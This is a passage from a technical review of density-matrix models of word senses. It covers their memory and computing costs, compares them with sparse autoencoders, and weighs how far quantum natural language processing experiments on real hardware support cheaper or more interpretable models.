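| Five sense vectors per word | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 4.1 GB |
| The distinct entries of each density matrix | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 1,700 GB |

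Storing only B, the matrix of sense columns, instead of BBᵀ reduces memory by a factor of about 410. B is a list of five sense vectors, each scaled to include its weight, so the saving comes from the small number of senses per word. A multi-sense model without density matrices has the same saving.

Merging the senses into a density matrix hardly compresses them any further. Different lists of five senses give the same density matrix if a 5 × 5 orthogonal matrix links them, and such a matrix has ten free numbers. The merged matrix therefore requires 20,470 numbers, compared with 20,480 for the list. Without those ten numbers, the actual senses cannot be distinguished from the other lists that give the same density matrix, so they cannot be recovered.

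The full matrix does save memory when it summarises many vectors, because its size is fixed while a list grows with every vector. In n dimensions, the matrix is smaller than the list once there are more than (n + 1)/2 vectors. In 17 dimensions that takes ten vectors, so the ten-sense version of multi-sense Word2DM has 170 numbers in its columns but only 153 distinct numbers in its matrix. In 4,096 dimensions it takes 2,049 vectors. BERT2DM, which mixes every occurrence of a word, could reach that number for common words, but a model with a few senses per word would not.

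### Running time

The amount of computation an n × n density matrix requires depends on the operation. Calculating the similarity tr(ρσ) takes n² multiplications, because the trace equals the sum of the products of matching entries and the full matrix product isn't needed. Finding the eigenvalues or the square root takes on the order of n³ operations, as does multiplying the three matrices in Phaser.

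*Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) gives the same cubic growth for a related model, which inverts and factorises one matrix per word at every sampling step. These operations take about 5,500 times as much computation in 300 dimensions as in 17.

If each word has only m sense columns, all these operations become much cheaper in a wide space:

- For similarity, the formula that Meyer and Lewis proved needs only the m² dot products between the two words' columns.
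- For entropy, the small matrix BᵀB supplies the nonzero eigenvalues, as in the method of Nikitin and colleagues.
- For Phaser, the square root of A = BBᵀ is B(BᵀB)^(−1/2)Bᵀ if no column is a weighted sum of the others. Applying it to the noun's columns one step at a time avoids ever forming an n × n matrix.

*Map of Encoders* (2026) uses the same shortcut for density matrices that describe whole sentence encoders. Its matrices have one row for each of N sentences, and working from the underlying embeddings avoids the need for memory that grows with N² and time that grows with N³.

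The table gives approximate numbers of multiplications at n = 4,096 for words with five senses:

| Operation | Full matrices | Sense columns |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 17 million | 100,000 |
| Eigenvalues | 70 billion | 100,000 |
| Phaser, with the square root | 200 billion | 300,000 |

Computing similarity from the columns can be slower in small spaces. With 17 dimensions and five senses per word, it takes 25 × 17 = 425 multiplications, compared with 17 × 17 = 289 using the full matrices.

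Composition can also change the number of columns. Phaser and Fuzz never produce more columns than the context word has. Add produces as many columns as the two words have in total. Mult can produce one for every pair of columns, so composing four words with five senses each could give 625 columns.

### Few columns make Phaser lose more of the noun

When the context word's matrix has low rank, Phaser tends to lose more of the noun as the number of dimensions grows. It keeps only the part of the noun that lies in the space spanned by the context word's senses, and five senses span at most five dimensions. If the noun's vectors pointed in random directions, a five-dimensional space would contain on average 29% (5/17) of their squared length in 17 dimensions, but only 0.12% in 4,096.

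Vectors of words that occur together aren't random, so the real share would be higher. But the context word should replace the noun more as the number of dimensions grows, unless context words also get more columns. Phaser's good results in 17 dimensions therefore might not carry over to a larger model that stores five senses per word. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to each context word's matrix might help, because every direction would keep some weight. This would need only one extra number per word.

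### The training costs in 2020

Meyer and Lewis trained Word2DM and multi-sense Word2DM on 2.8 billion words with one GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017. Each model took about 80 hours to train, with four passes over the corpus at about 20 hours each.

Scaling up these times won't give a reliable estimate for larger matrices, such as those with 300 dimensions, because arithmetic can't account for most of the time. For each target word, the five-sense model needs about 85 multiplications to compare the context with the sense columns and another 85 for the five noise words. Word2DM needs about 29,000 for each neighbour if its B matrices are square, yet Meyer and Lewis report about 20 hours for both models. Most of that time probably went into reading text and moving data.

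BERT2DM was limited by memory rather than running time. It ran for only a few hours on a 16-core processor but needed about 4.5 GB of memory per million words, so it was trained on at most 20 million words. At that rate, training on the full corpus would need 12,600 GB.

Most of the memory is used to store a BERT vector for every word occurrence until the program has computed how to reduce each one to 17 numbers. A vector of 768 numbers takes about 3 kilobytes, so a million words take about 3 GB before any overhead. The density matrices take much less space. A 17 × 17 matrix takes about 1.2 kilobytes, so 50,000 of them would fit in 60 megabytes.

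A program could avoid this by reading the corpus twice. On the first pass, it would add up the outer products of all the BERT vectors in a single 768 × 768 matrix, whose leading eigenvectors give the 17 directions to keep. On the second, it would reduce each vector to those 17 dimensions, add its outer product to the word's matrix and then discard the vector. BERT would have to process the corpus twice, but memory use would no longer grow with the corpus's length. The program's design, rather than the use of density matrices, therefore limited the corpus size.

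### What 17 dimensions do to the comparison

Meyer and Lewis chose 17 × 17 matrices so that their 289 entries would roughly match word vectors of 300 numbers. This makes the comparison fair in terms of memory, but the matrices act on a space of only 17 dimensions, while the vectors lie in a space of 300.

Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.24 in 17 dimensions and 0.06 in 300. Unrelated senses therefore overlap more in the 17-dimensional density-matrix model, which could explain why it did worse on single words. If so, those results are evidence against using so few dimensions rather than against using mixtures. The model's good results on phrases are also more impressive because it used far fewer dimensions.

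Counting 289 entries also overstates what the model learned, because only 153 are distinct and the five-sense version has just 85 numbers in its sense columns. Li and colleagues' 24 × 24 matrices are a closer match for 300-number vectors. With 300 numbers per word, each of the five senses could have had 60 dimensions instead of 17, and the program could still have computed density matrices for composition.

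Two further comparisons would separate the effects. The first would test ordinary vectors of 17 numbers, to show how much the small space reduces accuracy. Meyer and Lewis trained such vectors as an ingredient of Context2DM but report no scores for them alone. The second would give each sense 300 dimensions, to show how well the method performs when memory isn't the constraint.

### Larger matrices since 2020

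As of 2026, no one appears to have trained a density-matrix model of word senses on more text than Meyer and Lewis used, so figures for memory and computation at larger scales are calculations rather than measurements.

The word matrices in *Universal language model with the intervention of quantum theory* are 8 × 8, smaller than those from 2020. Each has 36 distinct entries, and the paper compares them with vectors of 36 numbers. The vectors correlated better with human similarity ratings on four of five test sets, but the highest correlation for either was 0.18. In Meyer and Lewis's tests, ordinary word2vec vectors reached a rank correlation of 0.66 on one of the same sets, so both of the paper's models had learned too little for the comparison to show much about which representation is better.

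Mishra and colleagues use much larger matrices, 768 × 768, on a GPU with 80 GB of memory. They compute the matrices from BERT's output for each taxonomy entry, so the program needs only one batch at a time. With complex numbers, 64 × 64 matrices gave results close to those of the full-size ones with 1/144 as many entries, but with real numbers, accuracy kept improving with size.

The closest thing to a large stored vocabulary is in *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (Moreira, Marinho and colleagues, 2025). They gave each of the 82,115 entries in WordNet's noun hierarchy a 128 × 128 matrix and trained all the matrices on one GPU with 49 GB of memory. The matrices contain about 1.3 billion numbers in total and take up 5.4 GB.

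These matrices have no negative eigenvalues, and dividing each by its trace would make it a density matrix. However, each one represents a single sense, because WordNet has a separate entry for every sense of a word. The matrix records how general the concept is, and it is trained on WordNet's links between concepts rather than running text. So the experiment shows that tens of thousands of medium-sized matrices fit on one GPU, but it doesn't measure the memory and computation needed to learn mixtures of senses from a corpus.

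Moreira and colleagues also tested two ways to reduce memory use and search time. Removing the weakest directions from each matrix made the collection up to four times smaller with a negligible loss of accuracy. To search, they flattened each matrix into a vector, which makes tr(ρσ) an ordinary dot product. They then looked for the ten best matches among 155,070 image captions. An exact search took 0.9 milliseconds per query with 64 × 64 matrices and 3.4 milliseconds with 128 × 128 matrices, an increase close to the fourfold growth in entries. An approximate search with FAISS, a standard library for vector search, took 0.5 milliseconds with the larger matrices.

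The approximate search replaces the 16,384 numbers in each matrix with a 64-byte code. This is enough to find similar items, but composing two words would still require the original matrices or their columns.

### The cost of sparse autoencoders

SAEs are the main alternative for finding senses inside a language model, but training one takes more computation per word of text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), training an SAE on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. That is roughly 35,000 tokens per second, similar to the 39,000 words per second that Meyer and Lewis achieved on a far weaker card. Much of the extra computation is unavoidable, because the language model has to process every token before the SAE can learn from it.

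The compute needed to train SAEs varies widely with the set-up. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports training 30 SAEs on each of three language models, with about 500 million tokens per SAE. Training all 30 took 17 hours on two A800 GPUs for Gemma-2-2B and 60 hours for Gemma-2-9B. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports using much more compute per SAE, with large dictionaries and 80 GB of training text. One SAE for Qwen3-1.7B took 116 GPU-hours on A100s, and one for the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 352.

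Evaluation can take more compute than training. In the benchmark study, training 16 SAEs on language models took about 84 GPU-hours, while testing them at many stages of training took 500 to 650 GPU-hours.

Larger dictionaries also need more data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) lists the training lengths for Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. The lengths rise from 4 billion tokens for about 16,000 features to 16 billion for about a million.

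An SAE can still store senses more compactly, because all words share its feature directions. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so an SAE with 16,384 features needs about 75 million numbers, counting one direction for reading each feature and one for writing it. Storing five sense vectors of the same size for each of 50,000 words would take 576 million numbers, and full density matrices would take 130 billion. However, an SAE with a million features needs 4.8 billion numbers, and using an SAE on new text still requires running the language model.

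## Does quantum hardware make the approach cheaper or clearer?

Quantum hardware has not so far made density matrices easier to compute or understand. The main language experiments on real devices were small enough to run on ordinary computers, and a quantum state held in a device is harder to inspect than a matrix in memory. The argument for quantum natural language processing, which designs language models to run on quantum computers, depends mostly on what larger devices might do.

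### The argument from 2ᵏ dimensions

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Its state is a vector of two complex numbers, and the joint state of k qubits is a vector of 2ᵏ complex numbers, so a noun vector with 4,096 entries would fit in 12 qubits. A transitive verb of the same width, with 6.9 × 10¹⁰ entries, would fit in 36. Coecke and Meichanetzidis point out that density matrices need no special treatment, because any qubit can be in a mixed state.

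DisCoCat suits quantum hardware because its diagrams and quantum circuits both describe how to multiply tensors. *How to make qubits speak* (2021) calls the model "quantum-native" and argues that simulating it on an ordinary computer would take exponential computing resources.

However, a vector encoded in 12 qubits still takes as much information to specify. An arbitrary state of 12 qubits has 8,190 free parameters, so preparing a given word vector takes at least as many numbers as storing it. *QNLP in Practice* (Lorenz, Pearson and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about training, and uses circuits with only a few adjustable angles per word. Such circuits can reach only a small part of the 2ᵏ-dimensional space. Measuring 12 qubits also gives only 12 bits, not 4,096 numbers.

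Loading existing word vectors is another obstacle. *A gentle introduction to Quantum Natural Language Processing* (2022), a master's thesis, notes that the full algorithm requires quantum RAM, which doesn't exist yet. Lorenz and colleagues avoid the problem by learning every word's angles from scratch on the task at hand, but the resulting word representations contain nothing learned from billions of words of text. Another option, which *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Variational Quantum Circuit Approach* (2026) reviews, is to process the text with a network such as BERT and pass its output to a small quantum circuit, but then most of the knowledge of language is in the ordinary network.

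### One sentence from text to measurement

In *lambeq*, Kartsaklis, Fan and colleagues (2021) present an open-source Python library that turns sentences into circuits. The sentence "person prepares tasty dinner", from the experiments by Lorenz and colleagues, goes through these steps:

1. Parsing gives each word its grammatical type. The two nouns have the type n, *prepares* has nʳ s nˡ and *tasty* has n nˡ, which together reduce to s.
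2. The program draws a diagram with one wire for each basic type. There are seven wires, six of which connect in pairs, and the seventh carries the meaning of the sentence.
3. Rewriting simplifies the diagram. Instead of preparing *person* and *dinner* as states, the circuit tests whether the matching wires of *prepares* and *tasty* are in those states. This leaves five wires.
4. Each wire becomes a qubit, and each word becomes a short series of gates with adjustable angles. In the version that Lorenz and colleagues ran for this task, a noun has three angles, an adjective one and a transitive verb two, so nine angles determine the whole sentence.
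5. The device runs the circuit thousands of times and measures all five qubits. The program keeps only the runs in which the four connecting qubits all give 0. This is called post-selection. Among those runs, the fifth qubit's results give the probabilities of the two possible topics, food and IT.
6. Training shifts all the angles slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, compares the errors, and moves towards the better side. This takes two evaluations per step, however many angles there are.

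Kartsaklis and colleagues ran the food-or-IT task with an ordinary tensor network and three quantum simulations, one of them noisy. All four classified every test sentence correctly. The exact quantum simulation needed about four times as many training steps as the tensor network, and the noisy one needed even more.

Post-selection discards a larger share of runs as sentences get longer. If each connecting qubit gave 0 half the time, 512 of 8,192 runs would be kept with four such qubits, 128 with six and only one with thirteen. The real probabilities depend on the words, but according to *Quantum Algorithms for Compositional Text Processing* (2024), no lower bound on them is known, so the running time could be exponential in the worst case.

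### A mixed word on a circuit

To prepare *bank* as a mixture, a circuit needs one qubit for the word and an extra one. A rotation puts the extra qubit in the state (√0.7, √0.3). A controlled-NOT gate then flips the word's qubit from money to river if the extra qubit is 1. The two qubits are now entangled, meaning that neither has a pure state of its own:

√0.7 (money, 0) + √0.3 (river, 1)

Discarding the extra qubit, which means ignoring it from then on, leaves the word with the density matrix that has 0.7 and 0.3 on the diagonal. Rotating the word's qubit to (√0.7, √0.3) without an extra qubit would give the sum of senses instead.

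The number of extra qubits grows slowly with the number of senses. Three are enough for any mixture of up to eight senses, so a 12-qubit word with five senses would need 15 qubits. Eisinger and colleagues credit Hoffmann (2021) with constructing density matrices explicitly on circuits, a year before Bruhn's work on learning them on circuits.

Such a circuit composes words by post-selection, which keeps only some of the runs. Suppose the earlier matrix for *flooded*, with rows (0.2, 0) and (0, 1), is stored as a two-qubit state. When the circuit connects it to *bank*, about 158 of 1,000 runs survive, 13 with the financial sense and 144 with the river sense (the counts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Among these runs, the two senses have the same weights as before, 0.085 and 0.915. Post-selection therefore disambiguates the word, but it also discards most of the runs.

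### Mixtures of sentence structures

Eisinger and colleagues use discarded qubits for their example "The dog broke the vase. It was clumsy". They treat *it* as a mixture of two ways of connecting the other words, and leave out a third reading, in which the event was clumsy.

The circuit has a control qubit that starts in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. It copies one noun into the second sentence if the control is 1, then flips the control and copies the other noun if the control is now 1, so each branch copies exactly one noun. Discarding the control leaves a mixture in which each reading has probability 0.5. If the control stayed in the calculation, the readings would form a superposition, which is how *Grover's Algorithm for Question Answering* (2021) combines the conflicting readings of an ambiguous phrase.

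More control qubits allow more readings. "Bill eats and drinks. Mary does too" has three readings, and "The man saw the woman on the mountain with a telescope" has at least nine.

The experiment was much simpler than these examples. Eisinger and colleagues used 16 sentences, such as "pasta is tasty" (true) and "men are delicious" (false), and trained the model on a simulated quantum computer. The model classified all the sentences correctly, but they did not compare it with a classical baseline. They then mixed pairs of sentences with opposite labels, such as "men are hungry" and "pancakes are hungry", setting each weight to 0.5 by hand.

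A perfect model would give an even mixture of true and false, with an entropy of 1 bit. The average entropy was 0.642 bits, or 0.445 with the natural logarithm. The score for *true* was 0.694 instead of 0.5. Eisinger and colleagues attribute this difference to the model being more reliable on true sentences.

That explains only part of the imbalance. On their own, true sentences scored 0.874 for *true* and false ones scored 0.281, so an even mixture should score 0.578. A score of 0.694 would require weights of about 0.7 and 0.3. Post-selection might have kept more runs for one sentence than for the other, but the paper doesn't discuss this.

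The experiment shows that a circuit can hold a mixture of two sentence meanings, but not that a model can learn which reading is likelier. Eisinger and colleagues suggest doing this by teaching the model that vases can't be clumsy, then keeping only the part of the mixture that comes out as true.

### Experiments on real devices

The first such experiment on a quantum computer, in 2020, used 16 short sentences. Lorenz and colleagues then tested two larger datasets on a five-qubit IBM machine. One had 130 sentences about food or IT, made from 17 words. The other had 105 noun phrases, and the task was to tell subject clauses ("device that detects planets") from object clauses ("device that observatory has").

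Both models learned on the device, and Kartsaklis and colleagues report that the results were significantly better than random guessing. In noise-free simulation, the average test error was 20.2% for the sentences and 27.7% for the noun phrases. The noun-phrase task is easier than it looks, because *that* has a different grammatical type in each of the two kinds of clause, so drawing the diagram already requires knowing which kind it is, which is the answer the model is meant to learn.

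Training on the device was slow. The food-or-IT model has 40 angles, and its 100 training steps took just under 12 hours with exclusive access to the machine. With 70 training sentences, two evaluations per step and 8,192 runs per circuit, training required at least 115 million runs. Lorenz and colleagues didn't expect to beat ordinary computers, and said the hardware was still too limited.

*Near-Term Advances in Quantum Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes further language tasks run on an 11-qubit trapped-ion computer and argues that the open question about quantum approaches is whether they are useful.

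The most ambitious experiment, reported in *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing* (Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues, 2024), avoids post-selection between words. It represents a whole text as one circuit, in which each character is a qubit and each verb is an operation on one or two qubits. The texts are stories made of sentences such as "Bob walks north", "Alice turns around" and "Bob follows Alice", and the task is to decide whether two characters are going in the same direction.

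The verb *follows* requires a mixed process. After Bob follows Alice, his old direction no longer matters, but quantum gates are reversible and can't erase it. The circuit therefore includes an extra qubit and discards it afterwards, so the density matrix here represents lost information rather than an ambiguous word.

Duneau and colleagues trained the words on an ordinary computer, using stories with up to eight characters. They then ran 369 stories with 9 to 30 characters on Quantinuum's H1-1, a 20-qubit trapped-ion machine. They reused qubits during the calculation so that the circuits would fit, including one that originally had 108 qubits. For each story they ran two circuits, one per answer, 50 times each. Accuracy didn't fall significantly as the stories grew. In exact simulation, this model had answered every question correctly in stories with up to 20 characters.

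The classical baselines were a small transformer, an older type of network called an LSTM, and GPT-4 as of April 2024. All three scored about 50%, which is chance, on stories with 9 to 20 characters. The transformer reached about 61% on the longer stories chosen for the device, but 52% on the full sets they came from.

Duneau and colleagues say that no fair direct comparison is possible. The quantum model had fewer words to learn because it replaced every name with *person*. It also had built-in rules, such as that going in the opposite direction means following and then turning around. The transformer and the LSTM had neither advantage. GPT-4's results from 2024 are also weak evidence of how models perform in 2026.

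Duneau and colleagues' paper includes a more revealing baseline, a perfect model constructed by hand that represents north as 0 and south as 1. Turning around flips the value, and following copies it. An ordinary program can do the same with one bit per character, so the task doesn't need a quantum computer, even though simulating the trained circuits exactly takes exponentially more computation as the stories grow. The circuits that ran on H1-1 were also small enough to simulate on an ordinary computer. For a version with four directions, the team simulated stories with 21 to 30 characters this way, using circuits that also fit in 20 qubits.

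Later work hasn't produced a clear advantage from quantum hardware. In *Practical Hybrid Quantum Language Models with Observable Readout on Real Hardware* (2025), Balauca, Balauca and Iftene trained and tested small text-generating models entirely on IBM quantum processors, with an ordinary output layer, and found that noise remained a significant factor. In *Quantum LLMs Using Quantum Computing to Analyze and Process Semantic Information* (2025), Laine estimated the cosine between sentence embeddings on a quantum computer. The ordinary calculation, used as the baseline, gives the exact value with one multiplication per dimension. *Extending the Frontiers of QNLP Beyond English* (2026) uses lambeq to sort Hindi sentences into positive and neutral. None of these models represents a word's senses as a mixture.

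### Training and noise

Large quantum circuits can be very hard to train. In many of them, the effect of changing an angle shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits and soon becomes too small to detect without an enormous number of runs. This problem of vanishing gradients is called a barren plateau. Duneau and colleagues avoid it by training on small stories in simulation and using the quantum computer only for larger ones. This works if the words learned from small stories still behave correctly in large ones, as they did for two directions.

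Noise can lower accuracy. In *Image Classification on IBM Quantum Computers* (2026), which tests images rather than text, the accuracy of a trained 12-qubit model fell from 79.1% in a noise-free simulation to 73.8% on a real device, a difference of only about four test images.

Noise causes a more specific problem for density matrices because it turns pure states into mixed ones. Suppose a device has a 10% chance of replacing a word's qubit with a completely random one. This raises the entropy of a pure state from 0 to 0.20, so an unambiguous word would look as if it had two equally likely senses with a cosine similarity of 0.9.

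Longer phrases need more gates, so gate errors accumulate with length. At H1-1's fidelity of 0.998 per two-qubit gate, a circuit with 100 such gates has roughly an 18% chance of at least one error. Context is supposed to lower a word's entropy, but on a noisy device the gates for each added word also raise it. Duneau and colleagues' task is less sensitive to this added entropy because it only compares two probabilities. In their simulations, noise at H1-1's level didn't reduce accuracy for stories with up to 20 characters, but much stronger noise did, especially for longer stories.

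### Reading a density matrix off a device

A density matrix is harder to read from a quantum computer than from ordinary memory, because a measurement gives only one result per qubit and destroys the state. Finding the whole matrix requires preparing the same state many times and measuring it along different axes, a procedure called state tomography.

One qubit has three unknown numbers, which three kinds of measurement can determine. With 2,500 runs of each, the standard error of each probability is at most 0.01. For k qubits, the density matrix has 4ᵏ − 1 unknown numbers, and the standard method uses 3ᵏ combinations of axes:

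| Qubits | Dimensions | Unknown numbers | Combinations of axes | Runs, at 2,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7,500 |
| 4 | 16 | 255 | 81 | 202,500 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 531,441 | 1.3 billion |

Four qubits provide 16 dimensions, one too few for the 17-dimensional matrices of Meyer and Lewis. If post-selection keeps only one run in 16, the device has to perform 16 times as many runs to get the same number of usable results. Noise would also affect the result.

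Some properties take much less work to measure on quantum hardware. The swap test, a standard circuit for comparing two states, estimates the similarity tr(ρσ), and the number of runs needed for a given precision doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Running it on two copies of the same word's state measures how mixed the word is but, like entropy, doesn't identify the senses.

For small circuits, an ordinary computer can calculate the state from the angles, so neither tomography nor a quantum computer is necessary. When a whole text is hard to simulate, the best option is to inspect its words separately, because a verb that acts on two qubits is still easy to simulate.

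### Are these models white boxes?

Eisinger and colleagues describe quantum language models as "white box", unlike large language models, because these models build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words through linear operations. One can find the part of a circuit that represents *tasty* and see which noun it modifies, which is a more direct link between grammar and computation than most neural networks offer.

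A clear diagram doesn't guarantee that the learned word states represent meanings, though. In the food-or-IT task, training adjusts the angles for *tasty* only to help separate two topics, so they needn't represent anything about taste. A noun's state also has meaning only in relation to the other words. If the circuits are flexible enough, rotating every noun's state in the same way and rotating every verb and adjective to compensate leaves all the sentences' results unchanged.

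Duneau and colleagues adopt a definition of interpretability that takes account of this. A model must consist of freely combinable parts, and each part must have an interpretation that people can understand. Grammar meets the first requirement, but researchers have to check the second after training.

The best evidence for the white-box claim is the paper's own check of the word states in its model for four directions. These showed that the model had grouped north with west and south with east, because one qubit can't reliably hold four directions. The model still answered more than 80% of the questions correctly because few stories ended with the two characters at right angles, so its score alone suggested that it had learned the task.

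This predicted where the model would fail. Accuracy fell when the researchers added a left or right turn to the end of the stories, but rose to 100% when they added *follows*, as expected if *follows* correctly aligns the two characters. Inspecting the two-direction model also revealed a small error in *turns around*, which leaves a character facing the wrong way after 30 turns in a row.

These are proper tests, because the researchers used the parts of the model to predict its behaviour and then changed the input to check. But the vocabulary had at most nine verbs, and each character had only one qubit, whose state can be drawn as a point in a ball, unlike that of a 12-qubit word. The researchers also knew in advance what each verb should do, whereas for an ambiguous word like *bank*, finding the senses is the main difficulty. A useful next test would be to train *bank* as a mixture on one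 task and check whether the senses in its learned state predict how it behaves in another.
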